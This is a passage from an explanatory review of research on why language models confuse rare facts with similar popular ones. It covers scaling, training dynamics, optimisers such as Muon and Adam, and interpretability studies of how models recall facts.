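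Older work on attractor networks, which model memory in the brain, reached a similar conclusion about the storage method. Each memory is a pattern of active neurons, and the network settles into a stored pattern when it starts from part of one. Kropff and Treves, in *Uninformative memories will prevail* (2007), simulated the standard learning rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. With random patterns, the number of memories the network could store grew in proportion to the number of connections per neuron. With correlated patterns, this capacity collapsed, and it fell towards zero in very large networks.

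The collapse occurs because some neurons are active in many patterns, and their contributions to the noise add up instead of cancelling out. Kropff and Treves changed the rule to subtract each neuron's average activity, much as Abdulla and colleagues subtract the average key. Capacity then grew in proportion to the number of connections again, even though the patterns were still correlated.

However, the new rule made some memories more fragile than others. When the researchers removed connections, the network first lost the patterns whose neurons carried the most information, while less informative patterns survived. Kropff and Treves define a neuron's "popularity" as the number of patterns it is active in, not how often a fact appears, and their network stores each pattern once. Their results show that similar memories can fail at different rates, but not that a popular memory replaces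 a rare one.

A network can also settle into a pattern it never stored. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that creates new stable patterns at the average of nearby stored ones. Each stored pattern has influence only within a fixed distance. If that distance is 1 and two patterns are 1.5 apart, neither affects the other, so the memory can recall both exactly. But their midpoint is 0.75 from each, within range of both, and becomes a third stable pattern.

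Older attractor networks form false memories when they store too many patterns, but the network Hoover and colleagues tested can form them with only two. When Hoover's team stored compressed images in it, some of the false memories, which were averages of the stored patterns, looked like plausible new pictures, though many were blurry. They note a possible parallel with hallucinations in language models.

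The parallel is limited, because the effect depends on the special energy function they designed. With the standard function, which is closely related to attention, new patterns form only when stored ones merge and the network can no longer recall them separately. An average also differs from the blend in the biography of Hult, because a language model has to choose actual words and can't average two cities such as Lisbon and Oslo.

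### Evidence from invented references

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect these ideas to the errors of large language models. It proposes that a model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is larger than the noise. The signal grows with the fact's frequency in the training data. The noise comes from the fact's random overlap with all other facts and has a typical size of 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. Since D grows with the size of the model, a larger model can recall rarer facts.

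To test this, they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex database, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant. The quality score is the product of the two results and ranges from 0 to 1.

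The main analysis uses 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They come from four families and have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues fitted the equation

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. These are the predictions for two model sizes:

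| Model size | Climate change | Rural dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Under this equation, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. The equation accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42.1%, and the number of works adds another 17.8%. Quality rose with the number of works for 37 of the 38 models.

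The papers that larger models recalled correctly also tended to have fewer citations. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 and 589 for two versions of the 405-billion-parameter model. The trend held across ten models from four families. The signal-to-noise account predicts this trend, because papers with many citations probably appear more often in the training data, so a small model should recall mainly famous ones. But the trend would also appear if larger models had simply learned more facts, with or without crosstalk.

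The study is also correlational, because Smith and colleagues could not vary how often a paper appeared in the training data while keeping everything else the same. They had no access to that data, so they used the number of works on a topic as a proxy for frequency, but that number also reflects how many different papers there are to know. They describe their model as inspired by superposition rather than derived from it, and they could not test its assumptions about frequency and size separately. Models of the same size but with different training differed in quality by up to 0.23.

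Smith also co-founded SourceVerify, so he has a financial interest in it. The other four researchers checked the service independently. Its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time, and it never rated an invented reference as real.

The main limitation of the noise floor in explaining blended answers is that it predicts which facts fail but not which wrong answer appears. In the matrix W, the crosstalk on a question depends on which other facts are similar and how strong they are. Smith and colleagues replace all these terms with one typical value, which is the same for every fact in a given model. Their equation therefore doesn't include a competing fact or a popularity ratio, and it would give the same prediction whether a model replaced an obscure author with a similar, better-known one or made up a name.

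Some wrong answers look more like defaults than intrusions from similar facts. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues suggest that such models fill in common surnames instead of recalling particular researchers.

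Larger models' errors could include more blends. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama produced fully correct references 72% of the time and unverifiable ones 13% of the time. Many of the rest were real papers with some wrong details, as would happen if stored facts competed separately to supply the title, author and year. But the study doesn't report whether the wrong details belonged to better-known papers, and partial matches with real records can also occur by chance.

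### What should crosstalk errors look like?

If crosstalk causes blended answers, the wrong details should come from facts that are similar to the question and stronger than the correct fact. Details about a moderately famous person who resembles the subject should appear more often than details about a very famous person with a quite different name and occupation. Researchers could therefore predict the likely wrong answer from the similarity of the keys and the number of training examples. Common surnames that appear regardless of the topic would need another explanation.

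Most errors should also replace the rare entity's fact with the popular entity's. The question about Hult returns Holt's birthplace, but the question about Holt gives Oslo a score of only 0.6, against 10 for Lisbon. If the two facts were equally strong, both answers would be right in this model. A general tendency to guess common answers would produce the same pattern, so testing the effect of similarity is more informative.

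Under crosstalk, the rare fact also still affects the output. Oslo's score of 1 is too low to win, but the birthplaces of unrelated people score close to 0, so the correct answer should often come second. If the model had never learned where Hult was born, nothing would raise Oslo's score above those of other cities.

Wider models should make fewer of these errors, but the benefit should depend on why the keys overlap. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions halves the typical similarity of random keys, from about 0.03 to 0.016. It doesn't automatically reduce a similarity of 0.6 that comes from shared words or related meanings, although the extra dimensions make it easier for training to separate the facts. As models get wider, they should stop confusing Hult with unrelated bakers before they stop confusing her with Holt.

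## Do larger models and longer training make it better or worse?

In the two founding papers, larger models overshadow more. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, larger models start to overshadow sooner but also recover sooner, and the error disappears with enough training. The effect of size is weaker than the founding papers suggest, and the results may conflict partly because the researchers stopped training at different points and measured different things. Recovery depends on training on each rare fact many times, and web text seldom repeats rare facts that often.

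### How strong is the effect of size?

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues called their result inverse scaling, meaning that models get worse at a task as they grow. They compared it to an earlier finding that larger models are harder to keep from repeating common sequences of words, such as proverbs. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues described the effect of model size with a law of the same form as those for ratio and length, R(S) = γ log(S/S_c), where S is the number of parameters. They argue that larger models compress information more efficiently, and so tend to merge a rare fact into the frequent pattern it resembles.

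The cleanest comparison uses Pythia, a family of models that share a design. These are the relative hallucination rates from 2024 on random tokens:

| Pythia model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410M | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1B | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4B | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
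| 2.8B | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The largest model has 17.5 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its average rate is only 4.8 percentage points higher. The three models in between have almost identical averages. By comparison, increasing the popularity ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 raised the five models' average rate from 54.5% to 93.7%.

The direction of the effect of model size also depends on the ratio. At 10:1, the 2.8B model's rate is 16.8 points higher than the 160M model's, but at 100:1 it is 3.1 points lower, a reversal that the average doesn't show.

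The 2024 paper also reports a second set of rates for random tokens, from its tests of ways to detect and correct the error. In this set, Pythia-1B averages 35.1% instead of 78.4%, Phi-2 43.2% instead of 88.7%, and Llama-2-7B 81.0% instead of 90.3%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The second set would support a much steeper size trend, but some unreported change in the experiment moved Pythia-1B's rate by 43 points, about nine times the gap between the smallest and largest Pythia models.

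The trend looks stronger on natural language. On event times, the average rate was 21.0% for Pythia-410M and 56.4% for Llama-2-7B. But Phi-2, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 38.4%, while GPT-J, with 6 billion, averaged 33.4%. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B are about the same size but differ by nearly eight points.

These models come from different families, so they differ in design and earlier training as well as size. Zhang and colleagues also used a batch size of 16 for Pythia and Phi-2 but 1 for GPT-J, Mistral and Llama. Batch size is the number of examples a model processes before each update, so over 40 passes through the same data, the three largest models received 16 times as many updates. Because of these differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It also stops at 13 billion parameters, far below the 405 billion of the largest Llama model in the study of invented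 references.

### How the error rises and falls

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* tracked the error throughout training. The study trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on statements made of random tokens. Each statement had a four-token shared context, a one-token cue and a one-token answer. After every pass through the data, the study tested the model on 500 dominant questions and 500 rare ones.

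They varied one factor at a time. The popularity ratio was 5, 25 or 100, and the dataset had 0.26 million, 2.6 million or 26 million tokens. In most runs, the relative hallucination rate climbed to nearly 100%, stayed there for a while and finally fell to zero. The three factors changed the timing:

| Change | Start of overshadowing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Higher popularity ratio | Earlier | Faster |
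| Larger model | Earlier | Faster |
| More training data | Earlier | Slower |

The researchers think that larger models pick up the dominant pattern faster because they generalise better, and then recover faster because they are better at telling the cues apart. They compared model sizes only at a ratio of 5 with 2.6 million tokens, and used only the 70M model to compare ratios and dataset sizes. The results therefore don't show how a large model behaves when the ratio or the dataset is also large.

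The earlier start with more data is partly due to measuring training in passes through the dataset rather than updates. If each six-token statement is one training example, a pass takes about 2,700 updates on the smallest dataset and about 270,000 on the largest, so a model can learn the dominant pattern within a single pass through the largest. The slower recovery is a real effect, and it would look even slower if measured in updates. At a ratio of 5, the largest dataset contains about 720,000 rare facts, compared with 7,200 in the smallest, and the model has to memorise each of them as an exception.

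A smaller experiment with invented facts in natural language gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the 70M model on 0.1, 0.5 and 1 million tokens at a ratio of 5. Recovery again took longer with more data, and it was slower than on the same number of random tokens. The initial climb was short or absent, which the researchers attribute to the model's earlier training.

### Why would the error go away?

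The researchers attribute the rise and fall to the rare facts' share of the training loss. If the popularity ratio is 5, meaning five popular statements for each rare one, and every statement starts with a loss of 10, the rare statement accounts for 10/60, or 17%, of the total. Most of each update therefore improves the dominant answer, and because the questions share most of their words, it also makes the model more likely to give that answer to the rare question.

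Once the loss on each dominant statement has fallen to 0.1, the five together contribute only 0.5. If the loss on the rare statement is still 10, it makes up 95% of the total, so the updates mostly correct that error. Training the memory of the two bakers likewise first makes the answer about Hult worse and then corrects it.

In the experiments, the overshadowing rate began to fall when the rare facts' share of the loss was near its peak, in models of different sizes. However, that share rises whenever a model learns the dominant facts first, so the timing would look similar even if something else caused the recovery. A stronger test would give the rare statements extra weight in the loss from the start, without changing the ratio of dominant to rare statements. If the rising share causes the recovery, the error should then not last as long, or never appear.

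The account also doesn't explain the effect of the ratio by itself. At 100:1, the rare statement makes up only 1% of the loss at first, and still only 50% when the loss on each dominant statement has fallen to 0.1. Recovery should therefore come later than at 5:1, but it came sooner. This may be because the 100:1 data contains fewer rare facts, as the researchers suggest.

### Can both findings be right?

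If larger models both start and stop overshadowing earlier than smaller ones, they will do worse in a comparison made while the rates are climbing and better in one made while the rates are falling. Zhang and colleagues tested their models after 40 passes, so each of their rates could be a single point on a curve that rises and then falls.

This could explain why the effect of size reverses in the Pythia table. A higher ratio speeds up the whole cycle, so the models at 10:1 may still have been getting worse when training stopped, while those at 100:1 had begun to recover. But the 1B model doesn't fit this explanation, because it has the lowest rate at 10:1 and the highest at 100:1.

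In 2025 Zhang and colleagues wrote that they trained their models until they converged, which usually means that the loss had stopped falling. Their appendix lists 40 passes over the training data. When common statements outnumber rare ones 100 to 1, the total loss can look almost flat while the model still gets the rare answers wrong. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* used the same learning rate and, for Pythia, the same batch size, so some of Zhang and colleagues' models might have recovered in a longer run.

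Timing doesn't explain the natural-language results well. Fine-tuned models start overshadowing almost at once, so after 40 passes they should be recovering, with the largest ones furthest along. But Llama-2-7B had the highest average overshadowing rate on event times, even though it had made 16 times as many updates as Pythia-410M. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* tracked the error through fine-tuning only for the 70M model. How size affects recovery after fine-tuning is still unknown.

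Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. The relative hallucination rate can rise while a model gets better at rare facts, as these invented results show:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant questions answered correctly | 40% | 95% |
| Rare questions given the dominant answer | 20% | 57% |
| Rare questions answered correctly | 10% | 38% |
| Relative hallucination rate | 0.5 | 0.6 |

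The large model overshadows more by this measure, but it also answers nearly four times as many rare questions correctly. It makes fewer errors of other kinds because it has learned more about both facts. Overshadowing can therefore increase with model size even though larger models recall scholarly references better, a finding that held across 16 models.

The measure also exaggerates the error early in training. A model that gives the dominant answer to 5% of the dominant questions and 5% of the rare ones has a relative rate of 100%, even though it rarely gives that answer.

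### How often does a model see a rare fact?

Recovery in these experiments means memorising the exceptions, because the test questions come from the training data. Training for 40 passes shows the model every rare fact 40 times. Developers usually train large models on most web text only once or a few times, so a fact that appears in three documents may come up just a few times among trillions of tokens about other things.

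Longer training removed the error when it meant more passes through the same text, which repeat each fact without adding new ones. Adding text about new facts slowed the recovery. Training on more of the web both repeats facts and adds new ones. A fact that appears once in every 100 billion tokens appears 10 times in a trillion tokens and 100 times in 10 trillion. The longer run might be enough to learn that fact, but it also introduces rarer facts that appear only a few times. Longer training would then change which facts are overshadowed without ending the error.

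*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* similarly argues that overshadowing persists in pretrained models because the amount and variety of the data leave rare facts insufficiently trained. This is plausible, and it fits the low accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found on facts with few relevant documents. But it extrapolates from datasets of at most 26 million tokens, tens of thousands of times smaller than those used to train large models.

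*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on new knowledge also led models to answer questions about known facts incorrectly. This training weakened attention to the key entities in a question, so a model could afterwards ignore a distinguishing cue even if the rare fact were still in its weights. Developers usually continue training a model on new material after pretraining, so recovery from overshadowing may not be permanent.

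### Why the optimiser matters

Optimisers differ in how much they favour frequent facts. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so a fact that appears ten times as often has about ten times the influence at first. Adam, long the standard for language models, adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, splits the update for a whole weight matrix into directions at right angles to each other and gives them all the same strength.

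The two bakers show what this can do. Holt's fact appears ten times as often as Hult's, and their keys have a similarity of 0.6. When a memory chooses among many possible answers, the first gradient is roughly the weighted sum of the two facts. After one step, the scores on the question about Hult, whose correct answer is Oslo, are:

| Optimiser | Score for Lisbon | Score for Oslo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
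| Gradient descent | 6 | 1 | Lisbon |
| Muon | 0.55 | 0.83 | Oslo |

Only the order of the scores matters, because the step size can scale them up or down. Muon removes most of the advantage Holt's fact gets from being frequent, but it can't remove the similarity of the keys. If the similarity were 0.9, Lisbon would still have the highest score after one step.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, proved how uneven the first step can be when all the keys are at right angles. With 10,000 facts that have different answers, some of them 16 times as frequent as the others, one step of gradient descent that gives the frequent facts a probability of 90% leaves the rare ones at about 0.02%. With Muon, both groups reach nearly the same probability. The proof simplifies Adam to use only the sign of each gradient. With this version of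 Adam, some arrangements of the vectors for the facts give perfectly even learning and others very uneven learning.

In simulations with more steps, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts first widened and then narrowed for every optimiser. This resembles the rise and fall of overshadowing, but here it happens because the rare facts gain strength more slowly. Crosstalk isn't the cause, since keys at right angles don't interfere.

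*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long the delay lasts. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/(frequency × number of steps), so a fact that appears a hundredth as often needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Under Muon, the loss on every fact falls exponentially at nearly the same rate. These proofs also assume keys at right angles, and they compare Muon with gradient descent rather than Adam. Li and colleagues tested AdamW, a common version of Adam, only in simulations and on images of handwritten digits. On the digits, Muon was more accurate for the rarest group and about equally accurate for the most frequent one.

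Muon's advantage over gradient descent may not last when a memory stores more facts than it has dimensions. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* analyses this case with random, overlapping keys. If a memory has 1,000 dimensions and a fact's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power of −1.5, one step of Muon stores about the 10,000 most frequent facts, while one step of gradient descent stores about 10, leaving out logarithmic and constant factors. But gradient descent reaches Muon's first-step level after four steps in a simplified analysis, and both then approach the same capacity, so Muon learns rare facts sooner but does not end up storing more of them.

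Muon's early advantage over gradient descent also requires large batches. In the same example, larger batches stop helping gradient descent beyond about 32 examples but keep helping Muon up to about a million. With very small batches, the two store the same number of facts, because neither can learn a fact that isn't in the batch.

### Tests on rare biographical facts

Wang and colleagues also measured how well a language model learned rare facts by training a 160-million-parameter model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few of these people appeared very often and most only rarely. All the optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, Muon learned faster and was substantially more accurate than Adam, which did better than gradient descent with momentum.

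A separate test on web text suggests that Muon's benefit comes mainly from the MLP layers and the attention weights that determine what information to pass on, which researchers compare to an associative memory. Using Muon only for these parts achieved about 94% of its full improvement in loss over Adam, compared with about 9% from using it only for the weights that determine which tokens the model attends to.

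The biography test is better evidence about learning rare facts than about overshadowing. Wang and colleagues checked whether the first token of each answer was correct, but not whether the wrong answers belonged to more frequent people, so Adam's extra errors could be blended answers or guesses. The three overshadowing papers don't compare optimisers.

*Muon Learns Facts Better* studies a case closer to a model ignoring part of the question. It uses the artificial task in which Nichani and colleagues found that a model goes through a period of answering from the relation, such as "capital", while ignoring the subject, such as "France". With S subjects and R relations, gradient descent takes roughly √(S/R) times as long to learn the subject as the relation, or about ten times as long with 10,000 subjects and 100 relations. With the Muon optimizer, the two take about equally long. With a simplified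 version of Adam, the delay in learning the subject can be long, absent or even reversed, depending on the vectors.

The delay arises because each relation appears with many subjects and so occurs in training more often than any one subject. It doesn't come from a popular fact overriding a rare one, since every fact in this task is equally frequent. If the same thing happens in a full language model, Muon could shorten the period in which the model answers from the shared context alone.

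More even learning isn't always better, though. An optimiser that learns exceptions faster may also learn coincidences faster. *Muon Learns Facts Better* cites experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues in which Muon made it harder for models to find structure shared between tasks, or encouraged them to rely on misleading features.

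## What happens inside the model when the popular fact wins?

A rare fact can lose to a popular one at three points: when the model identifies the entity in the question, when it looks up what it has stored about that entity, and when candidate answers compete for the output. Crosstalk between stored facts would happen during the lookup. The most detailed study of overshadowing inside a model instead suggests that attention gives too little weight to the distinguishing cue. The main evidence about the lookup comes from experiments that change a model's weights, and it is hard to apply to ordinary recall.

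### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, correctly complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The researchers switched off parts of the computation and measured how the prediction changed.

The model first combines the tokens of a name at the name's last token, the only one that can attend to all the others. Early MLP layers then add information about the entity there. At the last token of "Joe Montana", for example, the words that best matched GPT-J's internal vector included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In GPT-2, switching off the early MLP layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

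Attention then carries the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last position in the sentence, where the answer will appear. In higher layers, it also carries information from the name. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the name lowered it by up to 60%. Attention also selects the answer. For 68% of the questions, an attention layer in GPT-2 ranked the final answer first in its output, although the same word ranked about 1,000th on average at the name's position.

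*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the selection is less precise than this suggests. Each attention layer has several heads, which can attend to different words. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, some heads attend to "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in the country of" and promote words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads attend to "country of" and promote "Italy", "Spain" and other countries. "Italy" is the only word that both groups promote, so it has the highest total when the model adds up the contributions.

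The heads that attend to the name often promote irrelevant facts as well as relevant ones. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the sentence is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The heads that attend to the relation promote some answers more than others, and which answers they promote hardly changes with the subject. A popular answer can therefore have an advantage even if no similar entity interferes.

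Suppose a model has to complete "Anna Hult was born in the city of", where the correct answer is Oslo and the better-known Anna Holt is from Lisbon. In this invented example, the relation always adds 3 points to London and 1 point each to Oslo and Lisbon:

| What happens | Name adds to Oslo | Name adds to Lisbon | Total for Oslo | Total for Lisbon | Total for London | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
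| Correct recall | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Oslo |
| Identification: the model mistakes Hult for Holt | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 | Lisbon |
| Lookup: Holt's fact intrudes | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | Lisbon |
| Competition: Hult's fact is too weak | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | London |

The model gives the same wrong answer whether it mistakes Hult for Holt or Holt's fact intrudes. Oslo ranks second among the model's possible answers if Holt's fact intrudes, but last if the model has mistaken one woman for the other. When Hult's fact is too weak, the model answers with a city it tends to give for anyone.

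Both studies examined questions that the models could answer. Geva and colleagues kept only correct predictions, and Chughtai and colleagues kept questions for which the correct answer was among the top ten candidates. Their results show where recall could fail, but they don't establish where it fails when a popular fact wins.

### Do all models recall facts this way?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that the components most important for recalling facts differ between models. They added noise to the name in a question, then restored one component at a time to see how much of the correct answer's probability came back. In GPT-2 and a small Llama model, the early MLP layers mattered most, as in the earlier work. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, early attention layers contributed more. A DeepSeek model gave the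 same result as Qwen, but it is a distilled model built on Qwen, so it isn't independent confirmation.

In a second test, however, cutting those early attention layers out of the restored computation barely reduced the effect in Qwen. Choe and colleagues concluded that the method did not suppress attention well enough, and switched to blocking five consecutive layers completely. After that change, attention again contributed more than the MLP layers.

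If attention does part of the lookup, crosstalk could occur there too. Geva and colleagues had already found attention heads whose weights link particular names to their attributes. In GPT-2, they found such a head for 30% of the cases in which attention extracted the answer, and in GPT-J for 39%.

A newer study nevertheless found that single MLP neurons in Qwen can control access to what the model has learned about an entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity, whatever the sentence says about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

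When the researchers reversed and tripled the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Neurons for 131 of the 200 entities passed this kind of test. The researchers then took questions that the model could answer with the name present, replaced the name with an "X", and activated the matching neuron. The correct answer was among the model's top five candidates for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

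The two findings about Qwen are less contradictory than they look. Yona and colleagues used a larger model and searched only its MLP neurons, so they could not have found an equivalent in attention. A neuron can also be necessary to the computation even if attention contributes more overall.

A neuron that responds to only one entity would give that entity a key that overlaps little with others, protecting it from crosstalk. But all 200 entities in the study were popular, and the effects were weaker in the other models. Obscure people may share neurons with others who resemble them, which would make crosstalk more likely, but the study doesn't test this.

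### Identifying the entity

Before a model can look up the right facts, it has to distinguish the entity in the question from others with the same or a similar name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured this in five models by collecting the internal vectors for names in many sentences and checking whether each entity's vectors formed a separate cluster.

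Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to the right entity. Inverse purity is the share of that entity's mentions that fall inside the cluster. Suppose a cluster contains eight mentions of Barack Obama and two of Michelle Obama, while eight more mentions of Barack lie elsewhere. Purity is 8/10 = 0.8 and inverse purity is 8/16 = 0.5. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62.

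The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 overall on names with more than one meaning. In Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.38 at layer 0, before the network has processed the context, to 0.87 at layer 8. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at layer 0 but clearly separated by layer 8. Scores were lower, at 0.66 to 0.8, for entities that go by several names.

Separate clusters don't guarantee that a model uses the distinction. Sakata and colleagues inserted the vector for an entity such as San Diego into a question about whether "X" meant San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2-13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better on entities with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18.

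The clustering test is also easier than an ordinary question. The models read each sentence twice, so by the second mention of a name they had already seen the words that follow it. The researchers then reduced each vector to 20 dimensions with a method that is given the entity behind each mention and finds the directions that best separate the entities. They also dropped entities with fewer than five mentions, because the centre of such a small cluster is unreliable. The models therefore represent the difference between many entities with ambiguous names, but the test leaves out the rarest ones, which matter most for overshadowing.

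### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can also recognise a name without having the fact it needs. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in a model's internal vectors that indicate whether it recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Strengthening these directions could make the model refuse to answer about entities it knew, or invent attributes for ones it didn't. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the last position.

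Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced related research on its Claude models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a default circuit makes Claude decline to answer, and features for familiar things inhibit that circuit. Hallucinations can occur when Claude recognises an entity but lacks the specific fact needed to answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* gives an example in which Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to hallucinate when the researchers added internal signals of familiarity.

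*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) also found that a model's familiarity with an entity doesn't guarantee reliable facts about it. The study measured how widely a name's activations were spread in Bielik, a Polish language model. This measure almost perfectly distinguished entities the model knew from real ones it didn't, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Two Gemma models showed the same broad pattern on the same Polish data.

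If Hult's name is similar enough to Holt's, it might trigger the model's familiarity signal for Holt, and the model would then answer when it should have declined. This could explain why overshadowed answers sound confident. Which wrong answer appears depends on what the lookup returns and which answers the question makes more likely, not on the familiarity signal.

### Attention to the distinguishing cue

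*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* offers the closest look so far at overshadowing inside a model. Its circuit analysis represents the model as a network of attention heads and MLP layers connected by edges, and searches for the edges that matter most for distinguishing the rare question from the dominant one.

The researchers run the model on two prompts that differ only in the cue. For each edge, they compare the activation of the component that sends information in the two runs. They then use a gradient to estimate how a change in what the receiving component gets would affect the rare answer's lead over the dominant one. The score is approximately

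S = (activation on the rare prompt − activation on the dominant prompt) × gradient of the lead.

If the activation is 2 units higher on the rare prompt, and each unit adds 0.3 to the rare answer's lead, the edge scores 0.6. The researchers keep the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and call the result a knowledge circuit. The circuit can therefore include edges that favour the wrong answer.

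During training, overshadowing declined when the heads in the circuit attended more to the cue, and increased when they attended less. The researchers label a head "high attention" if it gives the cue more than 0.2 of its attention. That threshold is only an equal share, since the prompts have five tokens. High-attention heads appeared as overshadowing declined, and some disappeared when it increased.

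In one case, the researchers followed the two answers through the layers with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate state into scores for the next word. The dominant answer ranked higher until layer 5, where the rare answer overtook it. A head in that layer, a5.h1, attended strongly to the cue and passed its output to the layer's MLP. The rare answer's score kept rising, while the dominant answer's score began to rise more slowly. The head's attention to the cue seemed to depend on the MLP in layer 4.

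This case suggests that overshadowing occurs when the model misses the cue. If no attention head picks up the word that distinguishes two questions, later layers get nearly the same input for both and produce the dominant answer each time. In crosstalk, the cue does reach the memory, but the resulting key also retrieves part of a similar fact.

The two faults can reinforce each other, because giving the cue less attention makes the keys more similar, which worsens crosstalk even when the stored facts stay the same. If keys are sums of equally weighted word vectors, two questions with four shared words and different one-word cues have a similarity of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If attention gives the cue half the weight of the other words, the similarity rises to 4/(4 + 0.25) = 0.94. If it gives the cue double weight, the similarity falls to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5.

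The evidence that neglected cues cause the error is still weak. The researchers built the circuit from components that respond to a difference in the cue, so we would expect some of its heads to attend to the cue. Greater attention to the cue could also be a result of learning the exception rather than its cause. The paper describes head a5.h1 as important but reports no test in which switching it off restores the dominant answer.

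Low attention to the cue is also hard to interpret because, in the sample data, the cue comes at the end of the prompt. The model produces its answer at that same position, so the cue's vector is already there even if no head attends to it. Low attention may therefore mean that later layers get the cue in a less useful form, not that they never get it. A prompt with the cue near the beginning would better test whether attention fails to carry it forward.

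### Does the more famous candidate win?

Fame alone doesn't decide the final competition. Hu and colleagues used their questions about pairs of scientists to check whether models simply preferred the more famous one. They estimated fame from the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page.

In every setting tested, models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. GPT's error rate at its high setting was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Claude's error rate at its low setting was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Errors were also less common when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% by fame.

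A model has probably learned more about a famous scientist, which makes that person easier to rule out. The result doesn't contradict overshadowing, which depends on how often an answer appears in the same context as the question. A model may wrongly name Einstein when asked about relativity, but his general fame would do little to make it name him when asked about plant genetics.

### Which facts break when researchers change one?

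Another way to look for shared storage is to change one fact and see whether others change with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), using three Qwen models and one Gemma model with between 2 billion and 31 billion parameters. Yuji Zhang, the first author, also led the two founding papers on overshadowing.

The researchers built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. To change a fact, they trained the model to give a plausible false answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France. The training data contained 150 questions and answers with the false fact, plus 500 others to help preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. They then tested facts up to five links away that the model had previously got right. The flip rate is the share of those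 facts it now got wrong.

In this study, a fact is popular if many facts in the graph have the same answer. The fact that an obscure company is American therefore counts as popular, because many other facts also have "United States" as their answer. This differs from a dominant fact, which appears more often in training than a competing one.

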